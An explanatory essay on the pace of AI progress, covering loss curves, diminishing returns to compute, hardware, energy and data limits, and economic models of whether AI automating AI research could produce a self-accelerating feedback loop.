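Anthropic's loss record provides a further check on the acceleration. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, published it in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki's proposal. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or by 0.020 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 in November, so the loss fell by 0.043 a year after April, about twice as fast.

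The comparison slightly favors 2026, because the last model is internal and most of the earlier ones were public. Anthropic also uses different text from OpenAI, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR likewise sees a less clear acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This difference also fits the backlog explanation.

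### From lower loss to useful ability

Pachocki argues that a language model's loss matters because new abilities appear as it falls. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason productively in writing, and at a loss of about 0.76 OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. But researchers found out what each model could do only after training it. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

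The same fall in loss may also matter more as loss approaches its floor. If the floor is 0.5, a drop from 0.99 to 0.93 removes 12 per cent of the reducible loss, while a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 per cent. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence near the floor. If that is right, a flattening loss curve would be weak evidence that capability gains are slowing.

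Developers can also raise capability without lowering loss at all. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it leaves the base model's loss unchanged. Kaplan compared losses on OpenAI's record with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
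| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and still scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

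So the flat loss curve of 2023 to 2025 did not mean AI had stopped improving, and the steep one of 2026 does not show that capability grew seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's capability index changes slope when OpenAI's loss does. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that OpenAI's models relied on this more at some times than at others.

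People often say that intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, as in Altman's remark about resources. This is equivalent to the scaling law if we measure capability by how many times the reducible loss has halved. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount, about a sixth of a halving when α is 0.05, so tenfold growth in compute every year gives constant yearly gains.

Benchmarks also seem to support a logarithmic relationship between compute and capability. When effective compute grows tenfold, the score on a typical benchmark might climb from 10 to 90 per cent along an S-shaped curve, which is symmetrical only if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of compute. On the capability scale underlying that curve, multiplying compute by a given factor adds the same amount each time.

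The same scores can show increasing returns, however, when they are converted to odds. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes the odds of a correct answer from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase for ten times the compute. The width of these curves also depends partly on which questions the benchmark designers choose. The logarithm is a convenient summary of how AI has improved as developers added compute, but the evidence that it is a law of intelligence is weak.

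Steeply diminishing returns make extra compute a weak way to get ahead, but they also make a shortage less damaging. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, observes that because each step multiplies the compute required, American laboratories could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, losing half of it sets a laboratory back by less than four months.

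### Paying for practice and for longer answers

Developers have two ways to turn compute into capability after pretraining. They can give the model more reinforcement learning, or they can let it work longer on each question, which uses more *inference* compute (the compute for running a finished model). Ord examined how well each scales, using OpenAI's published charts of how its first reasoning model, o1, performed on a mathematics competition.

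On both charts, each multiplication of compute by the same factor raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, but the gain was about twice as large for inference as for reinforcement learning. An improvement that takes 100 times as much inference compute therefore takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers used to increase pretraining compute about a hundredfold from one GPT generation to the next. Ord estimated that matching the resulting improvement with reinforcement learning would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

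Scaling up reinforcement learning was affordable early on because it was a small part of the total cost. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from $101 million to $110 million, or 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase raises it to $200 million, and the one after that to $1.1 billion. Each increase brings about the same improvement, but the third makes the total cost 5.5 times as large.

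Ord concluded that the rapid gains from reinforcement learning would be hard to repeat once it used as much computing power as pretraining. The argument about computing power is sound if the training method stays the same. The estimate of the returns is less certain because it comes from one model on one test, and better training tasks or algorithms could raise those returns. Reinforcement learning also works better with a better base model, so the improvements in pretraining during 2026 may have increased the gain from each unit of reinforcement learning.

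A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If raising accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent takes 100 times as much inference, an answer that cost $1 will cost $100, and a million answers will cost $100 million. Ord also found that the hourly cost of some AI agents was getting close to that of a human worker. A benchmark that ignores cost would record the higher accuracy without showing that few people could afford it.

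Falling prices can offset much of the high cost of inference. If the cost of a given level of performance drops by 90 per cent a year, an answer that costs $100 now will cost $10 after one year and $1 after two. People who pay for expensive inference then get early access to abilities that later become cheap. The cost would hold progress back for longer if prices stopped falling, or if each new ability kept requiring far more computation than the last.

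### How long the supply can keep growing

Because returns to compute diminish so steeply, the pace of progress depends heavily on whether effort grows fast enough to compensate. Hardware growth already shows signs of slowing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

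In the geometric model, the number of steps a year is proportional to the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If hardware were the only input, a drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth would cut the pace of progress by about half. But if software efficiency also grows fivefold a year, METR's figure for January 2026, the growth of effective compute would drop from 30-fold to 12.5-fold a year, and the pace would fall by only a quarter. Software efficiency would have to grow twelvefold a year to make up the whole difference.

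Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster. In November, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all chips sold to date, largely because newer chips suit the work better. At that rate, capacity would grow 100-fold in about three years, enough to give every existing task 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

Cost is one limit on growth in computing power. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year while the price of a given amount falls by 30 per cent a year, spending rises by 75 per cent a year. Annual spending that starts at $500 billion would reach about $135 trillion after ten years, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Growth in computing power must therefore slow within the decade unless prices fall much faster or AI makes the economy far larger.

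Electricity is another limit on growth in computing power. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. If a site of that size increased its power use 2.5-fold a year, within about seven years it would need more electricity than the whole United States now uses. If computing power grew at that rate but chips did 40 per cent more calculation per watt each year, reaching that level would take nearly eleven years. Developers can spread the work over many sites, but that doesn't reduce the total electricity needed.

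Data is probably a less immediate limit. Under the recipe from Hoffmann's group, compute grows with the square of the amount of text. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations needs about 18 trillion word fragments, while Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion usable fragments of public text. Training on all of it once would take roughly 280 times as much compute, or about six years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Text written by AI systems and practice tasks for reinforcement learning can add to the supply, though high-quality material in some fields may run out much sooner.

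The limits on a single training run may also matter less than they seem to. Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some of its most capable ones, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and in many cases far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that better algorithms have contributed so much that a model's loss is now a better guide to its capability than its total training compute is. He thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ calculations in one run.

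Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, a shortage of chips would slow progress largely by limiting how many ideas researchers can test.

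## Research effort, and AI that helps with the research

Testing ideas takes chips, but somebody also has to come up with the ideas. Most recent models of self-improving AI describe this work with an equation from economics. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, used it to model how research drives the growth of whole economies:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

*A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means software efficiency. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which *A* rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive they are.

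The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and spending time coordinating. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. When φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make the next unit of *A* easier to gain, for example by providing better tools. When φ is below 0, each unit takes more research than the last. In the harder-steps argument, φ represents how hard the steps are, growth in *L* represents the supply of work, and any effect of *A* on *L* represents the help from earlier gains.

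Hooke's spring is the case where φ is −1 and λ is 1. The speed is then δL/A, or effort divided by how far the spring has stretched. The table shows the growth patterns for different values of φ when the number of researchers stays constant. These patterns match those in Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

| φ | *A* after *t* years grows like | Gain per year | Growth rate | Research for each doubling, compared with the last |
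|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the spring) | √t | falls | falls | × 4 |
| 0 | t | constant | falls | × 2 |
| 0.5 | t² | rises | falls | × 1.4 |
| 1 | an exponential | rises | constant | the same |

People who say that ideas are getting harder to find may therefore mean that each further *unit* of technology is harder to gain than the last, which is true only if φ is below 0, or that each further *doubling* is harder, which is true whenever φ is below 1.

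### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than 6 per cent as much to the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity everywhere they looked.

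Yet chips kept improving exponentially, because the industry kept adding researchers. If density doubled every two years for 45 years, it doubled about 22 times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. If λ is 1, these figures imply that φ is about 0.8. Each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more research than the one before, whereas each doubling of a spring's extension takes four times as much work as the one before.

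With a constant number of researchers, the same equation gives a 1,500-fold improvement over those 45 years instead of a 6-million-fold one. Chip density would still have doubled about ten times, and the yearly gain would have risen.

In the long run, the equation ties the growth rate of technology to the growth rate of the research workforce:

growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of L / (1 − φ)

At this rate, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. Many earlier models predicted that a larger research effort would make growth permanently faster, but Jones found that this did not match the record of industrialised economies. In his model, long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth. This matters for AI because a laboratory can copy a trained model much faster than a population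 can grow.

### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI, using a fixed stock of chips. If *C* is the amount of computing available, then the supply of research labour is *C* × *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting this in place of *L* gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ)

Each doubling of efficiency now has two effects. It makes research 2^λ times as fast, but the next doubling would take the same researchers 2^(1 − φ) times as long. Doublings get quicker if the speed-up is larger than the added difficulty, which happens when λ is greater than 1 − φ. Researchers usually write this condition as

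r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

When λ is 1, *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double their total effort to date. If *r* is 2, for example, doubling that effort quadruples efficiency.

The table works through three cases. In each, λ is 1, efficiency starts at 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | φ | Time taken by the first four doublings | Efficiency after 2 years | After 3 years | After 10 years |
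|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 year each | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years | 5.8 | 68 | infinite after 3.4 years |

An *r* of 0.5 corresponds to Hooke's spring, but with a pull that strengthens as the spring stretches, and it gains one unit every year. With λ at 1, the yearly gain falls only if *r* is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the gain rises while the growth rate falls. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion in this model, but it does not necessarily mean that progress slows.

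A high *r* leads to explosive progress only if the technology can do the work of the researchers who improve it. The chip figures above imply an *r* of about 5, yet chip progress did not explode, because denser chips did not replace the people who designed them.

Ord uses *r* for λ + φ, which has different values but passes 1 at the same point. He also notes that this kind of explosion is an explosion of labour, since the equation describes growth in the number of artificial researchers but not in their intelligence. Smarter researchers could speed up progress further, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

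### A case that barely beats a straight line

Self-improvement could also have much weaker returns. In the Princeton CITP post mentioned earlier, the computer scientist Ed Felten described a case where the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. He based it on chess programs, whose ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years even though computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, multiplying a designer's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its design ability.

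With logarithms to base 10, a machine with an intelligence of 10 might gain 1 unit a year, one with 100 would gain 2 and one with 1,000 would gain 3. Across these three machines, the yearly gain triples but the growth rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent. This growth is only slightly faster than the steady progress of the spring with an *r* of 0.5.

Felten, who had studied the theory of how computing resources translate into results, found such returns very plausible. He argued that people who expect an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different. That is a fair demand, but chess gives little support to either side. The same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in the odds of winning, and the chess record doesn't show which scale a machine's design ability would follow.

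### The time for one trip round the loop

The equations so far assume that research speeds up the moment software gets slightly better. In practice, developers have to build, test and deploy an improvement before it helps with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and shows that growth to infinity depends mainly on how quickly the generation time shrinks.

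If *A* starts at 1 and follows the equation dA/dt = A², with instant feedback, it becomes infinite after one year. If *A*² is instead added all at once at the end of each year, the first six yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. *A* still grows extremely fast, but it is finite on every date because only a finite number of additions have happened by then.

Infinite growth by some date requires infinitely many trips round the loop before that date. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen. If artificial researchers take over the work of doubling computer speeds and run on the faster computers themselves, the first doubling might take 2 years, the next 1 year and the next 6 months, so that infinitely many doublings take 4 years in total. But if the trips take 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. A thousand trips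 take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. Only finitely many trips then fit before any given date, so *A* never becomes infinite, no matter how much each trip adds.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might take only seconds to redesign the program that connects it to its tools, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fast kinds of improvement would probably run out if everything else stayed the same.

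Suppose the software in the table with an *r* of 2 doubles in efficiency on every trip, and no trip can take less than three months. The doublings speed up for about two and a half years and then settle at four a year, so efficiency grows 16-fold annually. Without the three-month minimum, efficiency would become infinite within a year of that point. A minimum generation time turns runaway growth into very fast exponential growth.

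This is a strong argument against a literal singularity, but a weak one against a dangerous acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Ord also warns that an *r* above 1, measured over a limited range, cannot show how far an acceleration will go, because the returns might change later or the generation time might stop shrinking. He therefore suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

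### Gains that get lost, and ideas that run out

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also includes a delay, but examines whether one small extra improvement grows or dies away over successive development cycles. Like Yudkowsky's *k*, the quantity that decides this is a reproduction number with a threshold at 1:

R = χ × a/σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity when nothing gets in the way, and χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. The frontier hardness, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder.

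This formula extends the condition on *r*. If AI supplies all the labour in Jones's equation and capability is the logarithm of *A*, then *a* equals λ, σ equals 1 − φ, and *R* equals *r* multiplied by χ. If *r* is 2 but only 40 per cent of the potential benefit gets through (χ = 0.4), *R* is 0.8 and each extra gain fades away.

The formula does not depend on the basic speed of research. A laboratory that doubles its staff and chips makes progress faster but also reaches the harder problems sooner. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification, and a loop could start amplifying before anyone noticed. Delay then limits how fast it can amplify. With an *R* of 2 and a delay of six months, an extra gain can at most double every six months, no matter how much research effort a laboratory adds.

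Burtsev expects *R* to change over time. In the numerical scenarios, the current approach to AI has a ceiling, and hardness rises without limit as AI approaches it. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to this ceiling and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way, with a delay of six months. The scenarios differ only in *a*, and the formula gives the highest value of *R*.

| Gain *a* | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
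|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose most of these values for illustration, so the years are not forecasts. But with a gain of 0.5, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than with no feedback, so feedback can matter a great deal without amplifying itself. With a gain of 3, *R* only just exceeds 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, yet AGI takes little more than half as long.

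In every scenario with amplification, the approaching ceiling ends it. A scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another period of amplification, much as a new method can lower the resistance a laboratory faces.

Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose an extra gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate for a single company could therefore fail to show an acceleration across the field.

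### Adding up several loops

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalise the threshold by drawing AI development as a graph. Arrows run from algorithms to AI capability, from capability to the rate of new discoveries, and from discoveries back to algorithms. Each arrow has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops. If the total exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates without additional people or chips from outside.

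For example, suppose that making algorithms 1 per cent better directly speeds up discovery by 0.2 per cent and raises capability by 0.5 per cent. If each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1.8 per cent, the capability gain adds a further 0.5 × 1.8, or 0.9 per cent. The total speed-up is 1.1 per cent, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of human reviewers reduces the 1.8 to 1.2, the total falls to 0.8 per cent and the acceleration ends.

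When AI supplies all the labour in Jones's equation, this total is φ + λ, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is. The graph is useful because researchers can try to measure an arrow directly, even if they don't know the full formula behind it. But the elasticities can change as AI improves, so a total above 1 may indicate only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

One cause is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described, in which the parts of training that AI can't improve come to dominate the total cost. Limited room for improvement has a similar effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half the maximum possible speed, perfect code would be only twice as fast.

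An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get much better at finding efficient algorithms, which are easy to test, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. The software loop could then keep speeding up with little effect on the rest of the economy.

Money creates another loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. This loop could push the total above 1 even if the software loop alone is too weak. It would probably be slower than the software loop, though, because a company has to win customers and build data centres before it can use the extra chips.

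### More tasks or more workers

Jones's equation treats research labour as one total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this assumption for AI. No number of first-year computer science students could plausibly do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

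The model therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. "Capability" here means the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" means how much work a given amount of computing does on them. Both have to improve quickly for an explosion to happen.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. If AI learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the laboratory still has the labour of 2,000 researchers. Its output can be at most double what the people could produce alone, and then harder ideas slow it down again.

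Efficiency alone is still limited by Thorstad's bottleneck. If a laboratory needs all the tasks in fixed proportions and AI can do 90 per cent of them, even unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would require AI to do 99 per cent of the tasks. The limits are higher if laboratories can partly make up for scarce human work by doing more of the automated tasks, but they don't disappear.

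Efficiency and capability therefore each have their own *r*, and the lower one limits growth. If *r* is 3 for capability and 0.8 for efficiency, growth is still slower than exponential. The calibration suggests that efficiency is more likely to have the lower *r*.

The model leaves out an important possibility, which is that superhuman judgement could drive an explosion. If AI becomes better than any human at a task, such as choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency. Within each task, enough mediocre work can still replace excellent work, so the criticism of Jones's equation still applies on a smaller scale.

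The 2026 papers also differ on what happens above the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, returns stay constant and feedback is instant, so any explosion reaches infinity in finite time. Either Ord's minimum generation time or Burtsev's rising hardness would prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration separately from infinite growth, which seems the most useful approach because even a temporary acceleration could make AI much more capable.

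### Ideas still need chips

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability* leaves experiments out of its model, but calls the computing power they need one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

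The better extra thinking can replace extra experiments, the less serious this obstacle is. In the table, *L* is research labour and *E* is computing power for experiments. Both start at 1, and only labour increases.

| How labour and experiments combine | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/(1/L + 1/E) | 1.8 | 1.98 | just under 2 |
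| √(L × E) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Experiments don't matter | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the square-root formula is right, the need for experiments halves *r*, so a loop with an *r* of 2 drops to 1, exactly the threshold. With the formula that approaches 2, each addition of labour helps less than the one before, and *r* falls towards zero. An acceleration might then begin but would soon end for lack of chips.

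Nobody knows which formula is closest to the truth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from how laboratories responded when the relative prices of labour and computing changed, but the results were inconclusive. Staff and computing power have both grown roughly threefold a year, so past progress is little evidence of what would happen if only labour grew.

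A promising reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training a test model takes 100 chip-hours instead of 1,000, a laboratory can run ten experiments in the chip time it used to need for one. When small models give reliable answers, the supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of artificial researchers, and the bottleneck disappears. But if researchers have to test an idea at the full size of the latest model, and that model always uses most of the available chips, efficiency gains don't allow any more tests.

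AI could also choose better experiments. If one idea in five works instead of one in ten, the same chips produce twice as many successes. But the success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so starting from one in ten, better choices could multiply successes by ten at most. Further gains would require ideas that bring larger improvements when they succeed.

Chips could be a bottleneck even if experiments used no compute, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme model of this bottleneck, capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training compute, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and min is the smaller of the two. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability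 from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Under this model, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress.

A less discouraging explanation for the pattern is that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in training runs of a fixed size. This is plausible, but leading laboratories have kept adding chips, so they have had little reason to find out how much progress such a search could bring.

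Laboratories could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly gives research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, then compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve very little, estimates of *r* based on years when staff and chips grew together will greatly overstate how much AI can speed up its own development.

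## How strong the feedback is so far

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one of the most detailed attempts to measure the software loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Fully automated research can accelerate on fixed hardware only if *r* is greater than 1.

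Their main evidence came from image recognition. Epoch AI had found that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field, a proxy for research effort, and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, total research effort would double about every 13 months while efficiency doubled every nine.

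Eth and Davidson also collected estimates for other kinds of software:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and few of those programmers and graduates were trying to improve algorithms. For language models, the most relevant case, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary Epoch AI analysis, which suggested an *r* at least as high as for image recognition.

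Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures. Better fine-tuning and tools multiply the gains from better training, which might raise *r* by a factor of up to 2. Software progress also gives AI systems new abilities as well as reducing the compute needed for old ones, and this might double *r* again. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year and automated researchers on fixed hardware would not.

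This final range is evenly balanced around the threshold, running from half of it (0.5) to twice it (2). Eth and Davidson still thought an acceleration at least fairly likely, partly because they expected AI researchers to find ways round a shortage of chips. For example, researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson also saw no reason why progress should run into a limit just above human level.

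Even an *r* below 1 would allow a burst of progress. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and *r* was 0.7, each doubling would take about 35 per cent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months.

The main weakness of these estimates is that they all come from research done by people using more and more hardware. The two upward adjustments are also judgements, and without them a median of 1.4 would leave little margin for the loss of hardware growth. The estimates make an accelerating loop plausible, but they are too uncertain to show that it is the more likely outcome.

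*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Davidson's earlier analysis to the wider economy. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Profits from better AI also fund more research in this model, which helps the software loop overcome diminishing returns.

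### What one better model has to add

These studies describe what would happen after AI had taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now, while people still lead the work. Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

1. *The return to research.* Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage rise in effort goes with an equal percentage rise in efficiency. This quantity is therefore 1.
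2. *The effect of efficiency on capability.* Each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. *The effect of capability on research.* This is the extra research effort that a laboratory gets from a model one ECI point better.

The loop sustains itself if the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency roughly double research effort, which would then produce the next doubling. This requires about 15 per cent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

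Nobody has measured the third quantity directly. Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. On the formula's logarithmic scale, that is 0.56 of the required strength.

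Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the growth in efficiency is just as uncertain. Their tripling comes from a study of pretraining alone, and they also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year for all of AI development. The table shows the results of their formula for both growth figures, and for the smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. A result of 1 means the loop sustains itself.

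| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Strength if efficiency triples each year | Strength if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The published estimates therefore range from a loop that is seven times too weak to one that is already strong enough. The whole range may also be too high or too low. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort yields less, and all the figures in the table are too high. But recent models probably add more to research per point than earlier ones did, and an average over 16 points hides this.

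In a 2026 research note for METR, two members of Cunningham's team described the calibration as very loose and as a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might end an acceleration, and they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, was more sceptical in September 2026. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means its current strength is 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham's formula gives a shortfall that large only with a low estimate of how much AI helps. If efficiency triples each year, the loop is about 7 times too weak if the 16 points raised research productivity 1.4-fold, and 3.6 times too weak if they doubled it.

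Naam's evidence for a weak loop includes OpenAI's record of its own research, where models needed human help on much shorter tasks than their benchmark results suggested. A graph from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks, but completing none autonomously. This dependence on people could greatly limit the loop. Naam calls the calibration tentative and says better data could change it.

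### A billion agents

Eth and Davidson expected automated research to involve the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. In October 2026, Naam argued that that many researchers would achieve much less than one would expect from their number. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many results. Alan Chan and colleagues assumed a larger effect, with software improving 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles.

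Naam distinguishes speed from the ability to solve harder problems. A large team of AI agents can work through many problems faster than one agent. But in the experiments Naam reviewed, adding agents did much less to help a team solve problems that had been too hard for it. The clearest evidence on larger teams suggested logarithmic gains or worse, and some of the gains may stop.

The formulas give similar results for a few agents but very different results for a billion. In the table, one agent has an output of 1.

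| Effect of doubling the number of agents | Output of 100 agents | Output of a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises 2.6-fold | about 570 | 2.6 trillion |
| Output doubles | 100 | 1 billion |
| Output rises by 41% | 10 | 32,000 |
| Output rises by 7% | 1.6 | 8 |
| Output rises by a fixed 1 unit | 7.6 | 31 |

OpenAI's experience resembles the fourth row. According to Naam, each researcher at the company used 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If research progress rose equally slowly with the number of artificial researchers, the loop would be far too weak to accelerate. An *r* of 1.4, calculated by assuming that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, would fall to 0.14.

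The number of experiments is a poor measure of what the extra tokens achieved, though. OpenAI has limited chips for experiments, so its agents may have improved the experiments without adding many more. It is also unclear how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two formulas to data from four laboratories and got conflicting answers.

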